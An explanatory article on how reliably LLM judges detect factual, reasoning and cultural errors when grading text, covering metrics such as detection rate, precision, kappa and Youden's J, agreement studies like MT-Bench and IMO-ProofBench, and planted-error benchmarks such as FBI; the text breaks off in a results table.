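# How Well Language Models Catch Factual, Cultural and Reasoning Errors When They Grade Text

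## How language models grade text, and what counts as catching an error

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM judge, also called an LLM evaluator, is an LLM that grades text, usually the output of another language model, by returning a score, a verdict or a preference. Developers use LLM judges to compare new models with old ones, to check the output of chatbots and medical note-taking software, and to produce scores for training other models.

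LLM judges often rank systems in much the same order as people do, but they also pass many individual answers that contain a factual, cultural or reasoning error. How serious this looks depends on the grading format and on what researchers count as catching an error.

### What a judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation (for example, one answer or two), the criteria, the text to grade and, optionally, a reference answer already accepted as correct. It can return a result, an explanation of it and suggestions for improving the text, though many judges return only the first two. The criteria are written in ordinary language, so a developer can switch the same model from grading essays to grading code by rewriting the prompt. Criteria that spell out what earns or loses marks form a rubric.

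Here is a short grading prompt, simplified from the kind that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used:

> Act as an impartial judge. Consider how helpful, relevant and accurate the answer is. Explain your view in a sentence or two, then give a rating from 1 to 10. The question was: "When did the Berlin Wall fall, and why does it matter?" The answer to grade is: "It fell in November 1991, and its fall opened the way to German reunification."

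A judge that catches the mistake might return this:

> The answer is relevant and explains the significance well, but the date is wrong. The Wall fell in November 1989. Rating: 4.

A judge that doesn't notice the date is wrong could return an equally fluent explanation and a rating of 9. The output has the same format either way, so someone who collects only the ratings can't tell whether the judge caught the error.

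The judge's other inputs depend on who built the check. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, observe that a general-purpose judge usually gets only the user's request and the reply, though some developers add a rubric or a reference answer. When the check is on a summary or an answer drawn from retrieved documents, the judge also gets the source material that the text had to follow. Standard templates have no field for the hidden instructions and policies that the graded system was supposed to follow.

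### Why judges replaced human raters and word counts

Developers previously had two main ways to grade open-ended text. They could pay people to read it, which is slow and expensive, or compute a word-overlap metric such as BLEU or ROUGE, which compares the words of a text with those of a reference answer. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes these metrics as needing little compute but handling open-ended text poorly. For example, changing 1989 to 1991 in the Berlin Wall answer makes it wrong but leaves nearly every word in place, so the overlap stays high. A correct answer in different words may overlap very little.

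The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues was the first systematic test of LLM judges. It reported over 80% agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4 and human voters, which did much to make the method popular. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions four assumptions behind the method: that LLMs can stand in for human raters, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they cost less. Part of its objection to the first is that agreement between people and a model is hard to interpret if the two were given different tasks. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later researchers tested LLM judges against those ratings using different definitions of fluency and different scales, one from 1 to 3 and another from 1 to 100.

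### Four forms of grading

Pairwise comparison demands the least of the judge, which reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It can do this without working out whether either answer is right. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which two chatbots were told that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, then asked whether the statement that bananas cost more than both was therefore true. Both wrongly said it was false. GPT-4, acting as judge, called both answers accurate and preferred the second because it was slightly clearer, although GPT-4 solved the puzzle correctly when the researchers posed it separately. A leaderboard would record a win for the second chatbot without showing that both answers were wrong.

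A judge can choose a sound answer over a faulty one without finding the error. It might, for example, have chosen the sound answer for its style. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) therefore also grades the judge's explanation, giving credit only if it identifies the specific error in the worse answer. An explanation gets no credit for saying only that answer A is more accurate, or for pointing to some other error.

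In absolute grading, the judge scores or passes a single answer without a better one beside it to make faults stand out, so it has to supply its own standard. Its scores may also not match its preferences. Li, Dong and colleagues point out that a judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them together. But absolute grading is often the only form available once a system is in use. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on clinical notes drafted by AI. It reports separately whether a judge scores a flawed note below an otherwise identical clean one, and whether it flags the flawed note when it sees only that note. A clinic has no clean version to compare against, so only the second result describes how a judge would perform there.

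Grading against a reference answer also requires someone to supply a correct answer and the judge to decide which differences from it matter. The judge then needs to know less about the subject, and the task can be easier when a question has one short answer. This method works less well when many different answers are acceptable, as with summaries. A judge that compares only final answers will also pass solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had mathematicians inspect solutions written by language models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the mathematicians found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems in the hardest set, which is at Olympiad level.

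Locating the error is the most demanding task. In *ProcessBench*, a model has to identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or mark every step as correct. One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution first subtracts 360 and correctly reaches cos 208°. It then uses the identity cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to get cos 28°. The right answer is 152. The later steps follow sensibly from the false identity, and it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a wrong value counts as "correct", so the benchmark requires only the earliest error.

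A judge can reject a faulty solution and still be wrong about where it fails. *Hard2Verify* (2025) therefore separately scores how well judges grade the whole solution, grade each step and find the first error. It describes grading the whole solution as more forgiving than grading each step. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), one reason errors are hard to locate is that a bad step can look plausible until its consequences appear, so a judge reading the steps in order may blame a later one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) finds that models struggle to locate the first wrong step even when given a correct reference solution, and do better with a corrected version of the student's solution that keeps the student's approach.

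### Factual, reasoning and cultural errors

A factual error is a statement that conflicts with the world or with the source. A well-informed judge can catch some factual errors from memory, such as dating the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991. If a summary reports that a company's profits rose when the article reports a fall, the judge needs the article to catch the error. Omissions are harder still to catch, because a medical note that leaves out an allergy contains no false sentence.

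A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what came before, or a calculation that gives the wrong result. For example, someone makes a reasoning error if they accept that bananas cost more than oranges and that oranges cost more than apples, but deny that bananas cost more than apples. The annotators' guidelines for *ProcessBench* cover calculation mistakes, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Omissions matter for grading because a proof with a missing case may contain no false statements.

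A cultural error is anything in a text that a reader from the relevant community would recognise as wrong or out of place. Thin cultural errors are checkable mistakes of fact or language, such as putting a festival in the wrong month. Thick ones are errors of connotation, tone, fit or missing context. For example, a grammatically perfect Japanese letter of condolence may use a word meaning "repeatedly", which mourners avoid because it suggests that the misfortune will return.

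### Measuring detection

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, and flags 40 of the wrong answers and 36 of the 900 right ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 36 | 864 | 900 |
| Total | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
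| Base rate | share of all items that are truly faulty | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Detection rate (recall) | share of faulty items that the judge flags | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| False alarm rate | share of sound items that the judge flags | 36 of 900, or 4% |
| Precision | share of the judge's flags that point at a real error | 40 of 76, or 53% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 0.45 |
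| Agreement (accuracy) | share of all verdicts that are correct | 904 of 1,000, or 90.4% |

The judge misses 60% of the errors, even though it agrees with the truth on 90.4% of items. Only 10% of the items contain errors, so a judge that passed everything without reading it would agree with the truth on 90%.

The judge also makes the graded system look better than it is. It flags 76 answers, so it reports a failure rate of 7.6% where the true rate is 10%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the general formula. If x is the true base rate, the reported rate is

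reported rate = detection rate × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

which here is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.076. Now take a second system that fails 20% of the time, and assume that the judge's two rates stay the same. The reported figure becomes 11.2%. The judge puts the two systems in the right order, but a true gap of 10 percentage points has shrunk to 3.6. The shrinkage factor is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, 0.36 in this case. Statisticians call it Youden's J.

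Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same judge would flag 200 wrong answers and 20 right ones, for a precision of 91%. If only 1% were wrong, the same judge's precision would fall to about 9%. Precision measured on a test set full of errors is a poor guide to precision where errors are rare.

For this reason Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound items that the judge passes. The judge in the example scores 68%, and one that passes everything scores 50%. The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. On a set of 1,000 responses of which 8.3% broke a rule, they compared one judge that caught 76% of the violations with another that caught 57%. The second had fewer false alarms and scored higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scored higher on balanced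 accuracy. Collot and colleagues want a judge for comparing models, and a team for which each false alarm does serious harm might still reasonably choose the second.

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, because a program that flagged 40% of answers at random would, on average, detect 40% of the errors.

### The same measure under different names

Results from different papers are easy to misread because some call a missed error a false negative and others call it a false positive, depending on which outcome they define as "positive". In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human rights violations, a missed violation is a false negative. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, a wrong solution that the judge accepts is a false positive.

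*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats valid output as positive, so it reports the detection rate as the true negative rate. In its tests, 14 models checked feedback on faulty student programs. They typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also treats valid output as positive, and calls the detection rate specificity. *OSReward* (2026), which studies judges of computer-using agents, avoids this confusion over names by reporting recall on failures and recall on successes separately.

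This affects F1 the most. The judge in the example has an F1 of 0.45 if faulty answers are the positive class and 0.95 if valid answers are. With valid answers as the positive class, the judge that passes everything gets exactly the same score, 18/19, so the first judge gets no credit for catching 40 errors. *ProcessBench* uses "F1" for a different measure, the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty items and accuracy on sound ones, which would be 0.56 for rates of 40% and 96%.

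"Leniency" has at least four meanings. It can mean the share of faulty items that the judge passes, which is 60% for the example judge. (The matching "harshness rate" is the false alarm rate.) *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines it as the share of the judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer, here 60 of 96, or 62.5%. *QEDBENCH* (2026) calls a grading lenient if the judge scores higher than the human expert, which would make 6% of these verdicts lenient. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses the average amount by which the judge's total exceeds the true total, which is 0.024 points per answer if each pass earns one point.

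### When a flag counts as a catch

Researchers also have to decide whether flagging a flawed answer for the wrong reason counts as catching the error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that an answer relies on a clause that is no longer in force. When any complaint counted as a catch, Qwen2.5 caught 62% of the errors and Gemma caught 76%. When the models had to name the replaced clause and give the right reason, Qwen2.5 fell to 33% and Gemma to 24%, reversing their order. The drop is large, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution because a program applied the stricter rule, and a human annotator agreed with it on only 35 of 50 replies.

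A measured false alarm rate depends partly on how thoroughly someone checked the supposedly sound answers. A researcher who plants one error in a text, or labels one type of error, may treat everything else as sound and count any other error the judge finds as a false alarm. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human reviewers examined 25 apparent false alarms from judges that were checking answers against documents. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error that the labels did not cover. Two more were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear.

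### Three points at which detection can fail

Sometimes a judge misses an error because it was not shown the evidence. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. The researchers showed a judge this cautious, well-written answer alone, three times, and each time it found no error. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A more capable judge could not have found this contradiction from the answer alone, though knowledge of building costs might have led it to question the answer.

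In other cases the judge has all the information it needs but misses the error. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a maths problem about buying books: five at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One chatbot had answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second chatbot right. The total is $280, which GPT-4 found when asked the question without the chatbots' answers. Seeing the wrong answer seems to have influenced its arithmetic.

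A judge can also notice an error but not lower the score enough. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with expert markers on real high-school exam answers. One student rewrote 2 sin x cos x as 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and worked with the wrong function from there. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, reasoning that the later steps were sound given the mistake. The expert gave it 2. Researchers would count this as a catch if they checked whether the judge mentioned the error, but as a miss if they looked at the score.

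It is not always clear whether a model failed to recognise an error or recognised it and did not deduct marks. Another student in the same study found the correct area of a triangle but skipped much of the working that the rubric required. The expert gave 9 out of 14, while Gemini wrote that some of the algebra was missing but treated it as implied and gave full marks.

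## Agreement studies and why good rankings can hide missed errors

Most of the evidence in favour of LLM judges comes from agreement studies. Researchers have people and a model grade the same answers, then count how often the verdicts match or check whether both rank the same systems highest. LLM judges often do well on these tests, but a judge can do well while missing most of the errors in the answers it grades.

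### Agreement with human voters

The usual starting point is the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties; with ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting.

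So GPT-4 matched people about as well as people matched each other. Leaving out ties makes GPT-4 look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers also recorded a tie whenever it changed its preference after the two answers swapped places. The 85% figure covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. Agreement also rose with the gap between the chatbots' win rates, from about 70% when the rates were similar to nearly 100% when they were very different.

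Readers need the 81% figure to interpret the 85%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that software engineering studies often compare a judge with a single label pooled from several people. If those people disagreed, the judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how closely one of them would match the rest. The paper therefore groups items by how much the people agreed and compares the judge with a held-out person within each group.

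The MT-Bench votes recorded which answer people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. In a separate test on ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 attempts. This fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand. Ten questions are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that a model can agree closely with people's preferences and still accept many wrong answers.

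### Grading olympiad proofs

IMO-ProofBench is a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half basic and half advanced, that each require a full proof. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 840 proofs by 14 models, then had an automatic grader mark the same proofs. The grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem.

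The grader's average grades for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. These figures are Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the grader can tell models that write good proofs from models that don't.

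The grader still missed high-level logical errors in individual solutions. One problem asks for a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for positive numbers that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A model took the standard inequality x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^¼ and "substituted" it into the given condition to get 8(xyzt)^¼ ≥ xyzt. This step is invalid because both sides of the new inequality are at most 2(x + y + z + t), so either could be larger. Luong and colleagues report that the grader can overlook plausible-looking steps like this one and tends to score too high. It also rejected an unconventional proof that an expert had given 6 points out of 7. They used only the experts' marks for their main results on proofs.

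Their test of single proofs gave much weaker results. Several models sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, and the best, OpenAI's o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time. Guessing would score about 25%, because the categories are roughly equal in size. Luong and colleagues say the gap arises because an average over 30 problems smooths out mistakes on single proofs and because the models in the second test had no reference solution or guidelines. The comparison can't show how much each contributes. The 54.0% is also a harsh measure, since choosing "almost correct" for a "correct" proof counts as a full miss.

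### Detection measured on its own

In a study by Jain and colleagues, judges accepted nearly all valid feedback on student programs but typically missed over three-quarters of the invalid feedback. The study used 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments. Language models wrote comments telling the students what to fix, and human experts labelled the comments from six of those models. A comment was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

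More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest detection rate, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid comments, 83.8%. It still separated valid from invalid comments better than most judges did. Its detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a judge that catches 25% of invalid comments and wrongly flags 4% of valid ones. But it would also have caused many more false alarms, which matters when over 90% of the comments are valid.

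The judges were poor at measuring a system's absolute quality. The experts rated 92.8% of the comments by the model Qwen Coder Plus as valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The study covers only one task, and all its judges date from 2025 or earlier.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One answer in each pair is objectively right and the other is wrong. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each, and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both answers in a pair therefore come from the same model and have much the same style, so the judge has fewer superficial clues. Each judge sees every pair in both orders and gets no credit if it picks a different answer the second time.

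GPT-4o scored 50.9% as a judge with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one. Tan and colleagues describe the first result as no better than random guessing. This is a little unfair, since a judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the right answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs. Still, it was a poor result for one of the strongest models at the time. Models were also about as good at judging answers as they were at answering the questions themselves. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly.

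Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9%, and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best score in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) at 93.1%. The newer score is based on judging each pair in only one order, which is an easier rule. This probably makes little difference for GPT-6, which changed its verdicts less than any other judge when the order of the answers was swapped.

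A score of 93.1% shows that the best judges can now handle most of the questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable in 2024. It is weaker evidence that they can catch the errors current models make, which may be harder to spot. The same study found that every LLM judge it tested performed near chance, yet was confident, on prose with no reference. *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on 3,808 tasks in which AI agents call software tools, reports that all judges level off at 77–82% accuracy on hard tasks when they have no ground truth.

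Picking the better of two answers is also easier than finding the bad texts in a pile of mostly good ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested the second task on long free-form texts. Poor outputs are getting rarer, and developers particularly want to find them. Finding them was difficult for both LLM judges and crowdworkers, but the models did better overall. Panels of frontier models matched the developers' labels better than panels of cheaper models did. So a judge that misses poor texts may still improve on the human raters it replaces, at least if they are crowdworkers and not specialists.

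### Why a ranking can survive missed errors

With p for a system's true error rate, d for the judge's detection rate and f for its false alarm rate, the formula that Collot and colleagues give for the reported error rate becomes

reported error rate = f + p(d − f)

For fixed d and f, the reported rate plotted against p is a straight line with slope d − f, and it equals f when no answers are wrong. If two systems have true error rates p₁ and p₂, and the judge has the same d and f on both, their reported rates differ by (p₂ − p₁)(d − f). The system with more errors gets the higher reported rate whenever d is greater than f. If d equals f, both systems get the same rate, and if d is less than f, the order reverses.

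d does not have to be high for this to hold. The table shows what three judges would report, on average, if each had a 4% false alarm rate.

| True error rate | Reported if d = 90% | Reported if d = 40% | Reported if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 29.8% | 14.8% | 5.8% |

All three judges rank the systems correctly, even the judge that misses 90% of the errors. The reported rates in all three columns also have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true rates.

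A low detection rate does make the ranking noisier. If the judge with d = 40% grades 100 answers from a system with a 10% error rate and 100 from a system with a 20% error rate, it will fail to put the better system ahead about 23% of the time, compared with about 3% for a perfect judge. With 1,000 answers from each system, its failure rate drops below 1%. Grading more answers therefore makes the ranking reliable, but the judge still misses 60% of the errors. Luong and colleagues describe this smoothing.

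Systems of similar quality also become hard to separate. In the study by Jain and colleagues, experts found 13.5% of comments invalid for the worst of the six models and 4.6% for the best. A judge that caught 25% of invalid comments and wrongly flagged 4% of valid ones would shrink that gap from 8.9 percentage points to 1.9. The other four models were within 0.7 points of each other, which the judge would reduce to about 0.15. A developer choosing among those four would need a very large number of graded comments to tell them apart using this judge.

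### How the worse system can win

All of this assumes that the judge catches every system's errors equally well. Suppose instead that one system makes obvious errors, the other makes subtler ones, and the judge's false alarm rate is 4% for both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate (p) | 20% | 30% |
| Detection rate (d) | 70% | 40% |
| Reported error rate | 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.66 = 17.2% | 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.36 = 14.8% |
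| Wrong answers that the judge passes, as a share of all answers | 6% | 18% |

System B makes more errors but looks better, and it leaves its users with three times as many undetected errors. With these numbers, B ranks higher whenever the judge catches less than 48% of its errors. Grading more answers doesn't help here because it only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but there is some evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on who wrote the text. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The two sets contain different questions, and each includes questions that the model answering them found hard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.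 Still, the results make a constant detection rate look like a risky assumption. Jain and colleagues make this assumption when they correct the judges' reported rates, though they acknowledge that detection could vary with the type of error or the model that made it.

A grader's false alarm rate can also differ between the systems it grades. A grader that rejects valid but unconventional proofs, as Luong and colleagues' grader did in one case, will underrate a model that often produces them.

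### What a correlation can and cannot establish

A correlation of 0.96 between a judge's average scores and experts' average scores shows that, for the systems tested, the two rise and fall together. This helps a developer who wants to discard the weaker half of a list of candidates. But the judge's scores could still be too high or too low overall, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. This is how the IMO-ProofBench grader could tend to score too high and still correlate so well with the experts.

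Correlations also depend on which systems researchers include. On the basic problems in IMO-ProofBench, experts gave the models average scores ranging from 11.9% to 89.0%, and a grader doesn't need much skill to separate models that far apart. On the advanced problems, all but two of the models scored below 25%, and the best scored 65.7%. Pearson's r gives a lot of weight to such outliers, so the 0.93 correlation may be a poor measure of how well the grader orders the models that scored below 25%.

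Percentage agreement has a different weakness, which is that two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, argue that studies which validate judges by exact-match agreement systematically overstate how well the judges discriminate. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

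The example judge agreed with the truth on 90.4% of answers but missed 60% of the errors. If it had flagged the same number of answers at random, it would have agreed on 83.9%, so its kappa is only 0.40.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are too strict or too lenient. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do legal research, compared several judges with experts on individual rubric items. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa, 0.726 and 0.715. But Gemini was much stricter than the experts. For every item that it passed and the experts failed, there were more than three that it failed and the experts passed. For GPT-5.4 the ratio was about 1.3 to 1. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 because its mistakes are more balanced, which matters when an answer has to pass every item in its rubric and one-sided mistakes add up.

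### Agreement and validity

Chehbouni and colleagues make a more basic objection, drawn from measurement theory in the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that misses the same false statement every time is reliable on that statement but not valid.

Researchers have mostly defended LLM judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human ratings. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, and it supports the judges only if the human ratings are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in the field, which found that researchers defined the same criteria inconsistently, if at all, and often gave raters vague instructions. They also cite evidence that correlations between judges and human raters can look artificially high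 when the raters are unsure of their labels.

Correlation with human ratings is also only one of several kinds of validity. Content validity requires a score to cover every relevant aspect of quality, which an overall preference may not do if the raters never checked the facts. Discriminant validity requires a score for one quality not to reflect another. LLM judges have trouble with this because they often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. These gaps matter less when a developer only wants to predict which chatbot people will prefer, because human preference is then the target and agreement with it is fairly direct evidence.

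Some benchmarks check LLM judges against each other. For *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial exams, a second judge's scores correlated at 0.94 with the first judge's and produced the same ranking of models. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four LLM judges graded 23 models on Brazilian exams for judicial posts, and their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. In a separate check that doesn't depend on agreement, all four judges gave near-perfect scores to answers written with access to the official rubrics. This shows that the judges recognise an excellent answer, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss in ordinary ones.

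Judges can agree because they miss the same errors. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three frontier models graded the work of 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts had a correlation of only 0.72. One text was a pitch to investors for a Chinese start-up that sold after-school tutoring. The judges scored it above 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections, but none mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Comparing the judges with each other could not have exposed this error because all three missed it.

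Song and colleagues then had each judge recall relevant background knowledge and write its own rubric before grading. GPT-5.1 lowered its score for the pitch to 3.7 and Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score to 6.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 9.9. At least two of the judges therefore had information about the ban that they had not used the first time. Across the wider set of texts used to test this procedure, the judges agreed less than before, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that much of the original agreement rested on surface features. That conclusion is less secure than the example, because writing separate rubrics would by itself make the judges disagree more.

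## Experiments that plant known errors

Researchers can test for errors that every judge misses, like the one in the tutoring pitch, by planting the errors themselves. They take an answer they believe is sound, insert one mistake, and have the judge grade both versions. If the altered version scores as high as the original, the judge has missed the mistake. The test works even when people disagree about how good the original answer is, as long as they agree that the change made it worse.

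A careful experiment also includes harmless changes, such as paraphrases, to measure false alarms.

### The FBI benchmark

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FBI, an early large test of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then alter the answers in 22 ways, such as swapping "electricity" for "magnetism", changing 1987 to 1887, or replacing the formula πr² with 2πr. Graduate students then checked the altered answers by hand. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain a real error and 516 contain only harmless changes.

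Five models served as judges: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically to grade. On average they missed more than half of the drops in quality. All five are long out of date, so these rates are little evidence of how current judges perform, but some of the patterns recur in later studies.

The table shows the percentage of errors that GPT-4 Turbo caught under four forms of grading. The last column shows how often a harmless change affected its verdict.

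| Form of grading | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with explanation | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
| The same, with a rubric | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 4% |
| Pairwise comparison, with detailed rules | 36% | 58% | 39% | 68% | 28% |
| Score against a reference answer | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% | 37% |

A reference answer helped a great deal, but this was a favourable test because the reference was the original answer, identical to the altered one except for the error.

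Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simple prompts worked better than rubrics when the judge scored one answer at a time, but the false alarms make this less clear. Across all 1,884 errors, the judge caught 51% without a rubric and 33% with one. But the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 22 percentage points without the rubric and by 29 with it, so the rubric judge was slightly better at telling errors from harmless edits. The rubric judge also had only three possible scores, which left little room to deduct for a small mistake. Widening the scale to five points helped slightly.

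Llama 3's results show even more clearly why the harmless changes matter. With a reference answer, it marked down nearly everything, giving a perfect score to only 13% of the harmless versions. It missed no more than 5% of the errors in any of the four areas, so without the harmless versions it would appear to have the best result in the study.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. When GPT-4 Turbo scored single answers and explained its scores, it caught 83% of numbers miscopied from the question and 75% of calculation errors, but only 41% of wrong numbers in factual answers. One likely reason is that a judge can redo a calculation from the question alone, whereas checking a date requires knowledge the question doesn't supply. But when the working was right and only the final answer was wrong, it caught 55% of the errors.

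Missing facts were harder to catch than false ones. Even with the reference answer for comparison, GPT-4 Turbo caught 48% of the cases where an important fact was removed, but all 91 cases where a fact was reversed.

### Errors noticed but not scored

Judges in the FBI study sometimes mentioned an error when explaining their score but still gave the altered answer the same score as the original. To count these cases, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo check the explanations for GPT-4 Turbo's 904 misses for any mention of a mistake. It found that 140 of the explanations (15%) mentioned one. Counting these as catches would raise the overall detection rate from 51% to 59%.

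The effect was much larger when the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to grade factual answers only for made-up content. It lowered its scores for 26% of the factual errors and mentioned a mistake in its explanations for another 23%, so almost half of the errors it seemed to notice didn't affect the score. This may be an overestimate, because GPT-3.5 Turbo checked the explanations for any reported mistake, not specifically the planted one.

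A score can also fall by too little to matter. In the tests with a reference answer, any score below 10 out of 10 counted as a catch, and by that measure GPT-4 Turbo caught 89% of factual errors. But it gave a 9 to 108 of the 483 answers with a factual error, and an 8 to another 68. With a pass mark of 8, 47% of these answers would have passed.

### Research agents

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges notice a fault in one step or one passage of the work of a research agent, a program that searches for sources over many steps and then writes a report with citations. They used a language model to plant the faults and had two annotators confirm that each edit introduced the intended fault and no other major one. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered versions: 140 with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools, and 200 in the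 final report.

Some of the changes are very small. One altered report recommends spraying crops with selenite where the original had selenate, a different selenium compound. Another swaps two citation numbers, so each claim points to the wrong source. A third reverses the advice about which traffic model to use when congestion is predictable.

In the main test, the judge read one version at a time and scored it from 1 to 5 on several qualities, such as coherence and factual accuracy. It succeeded if it gave the original a higher average score than the altered version, so a tie counted as a failure.

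| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

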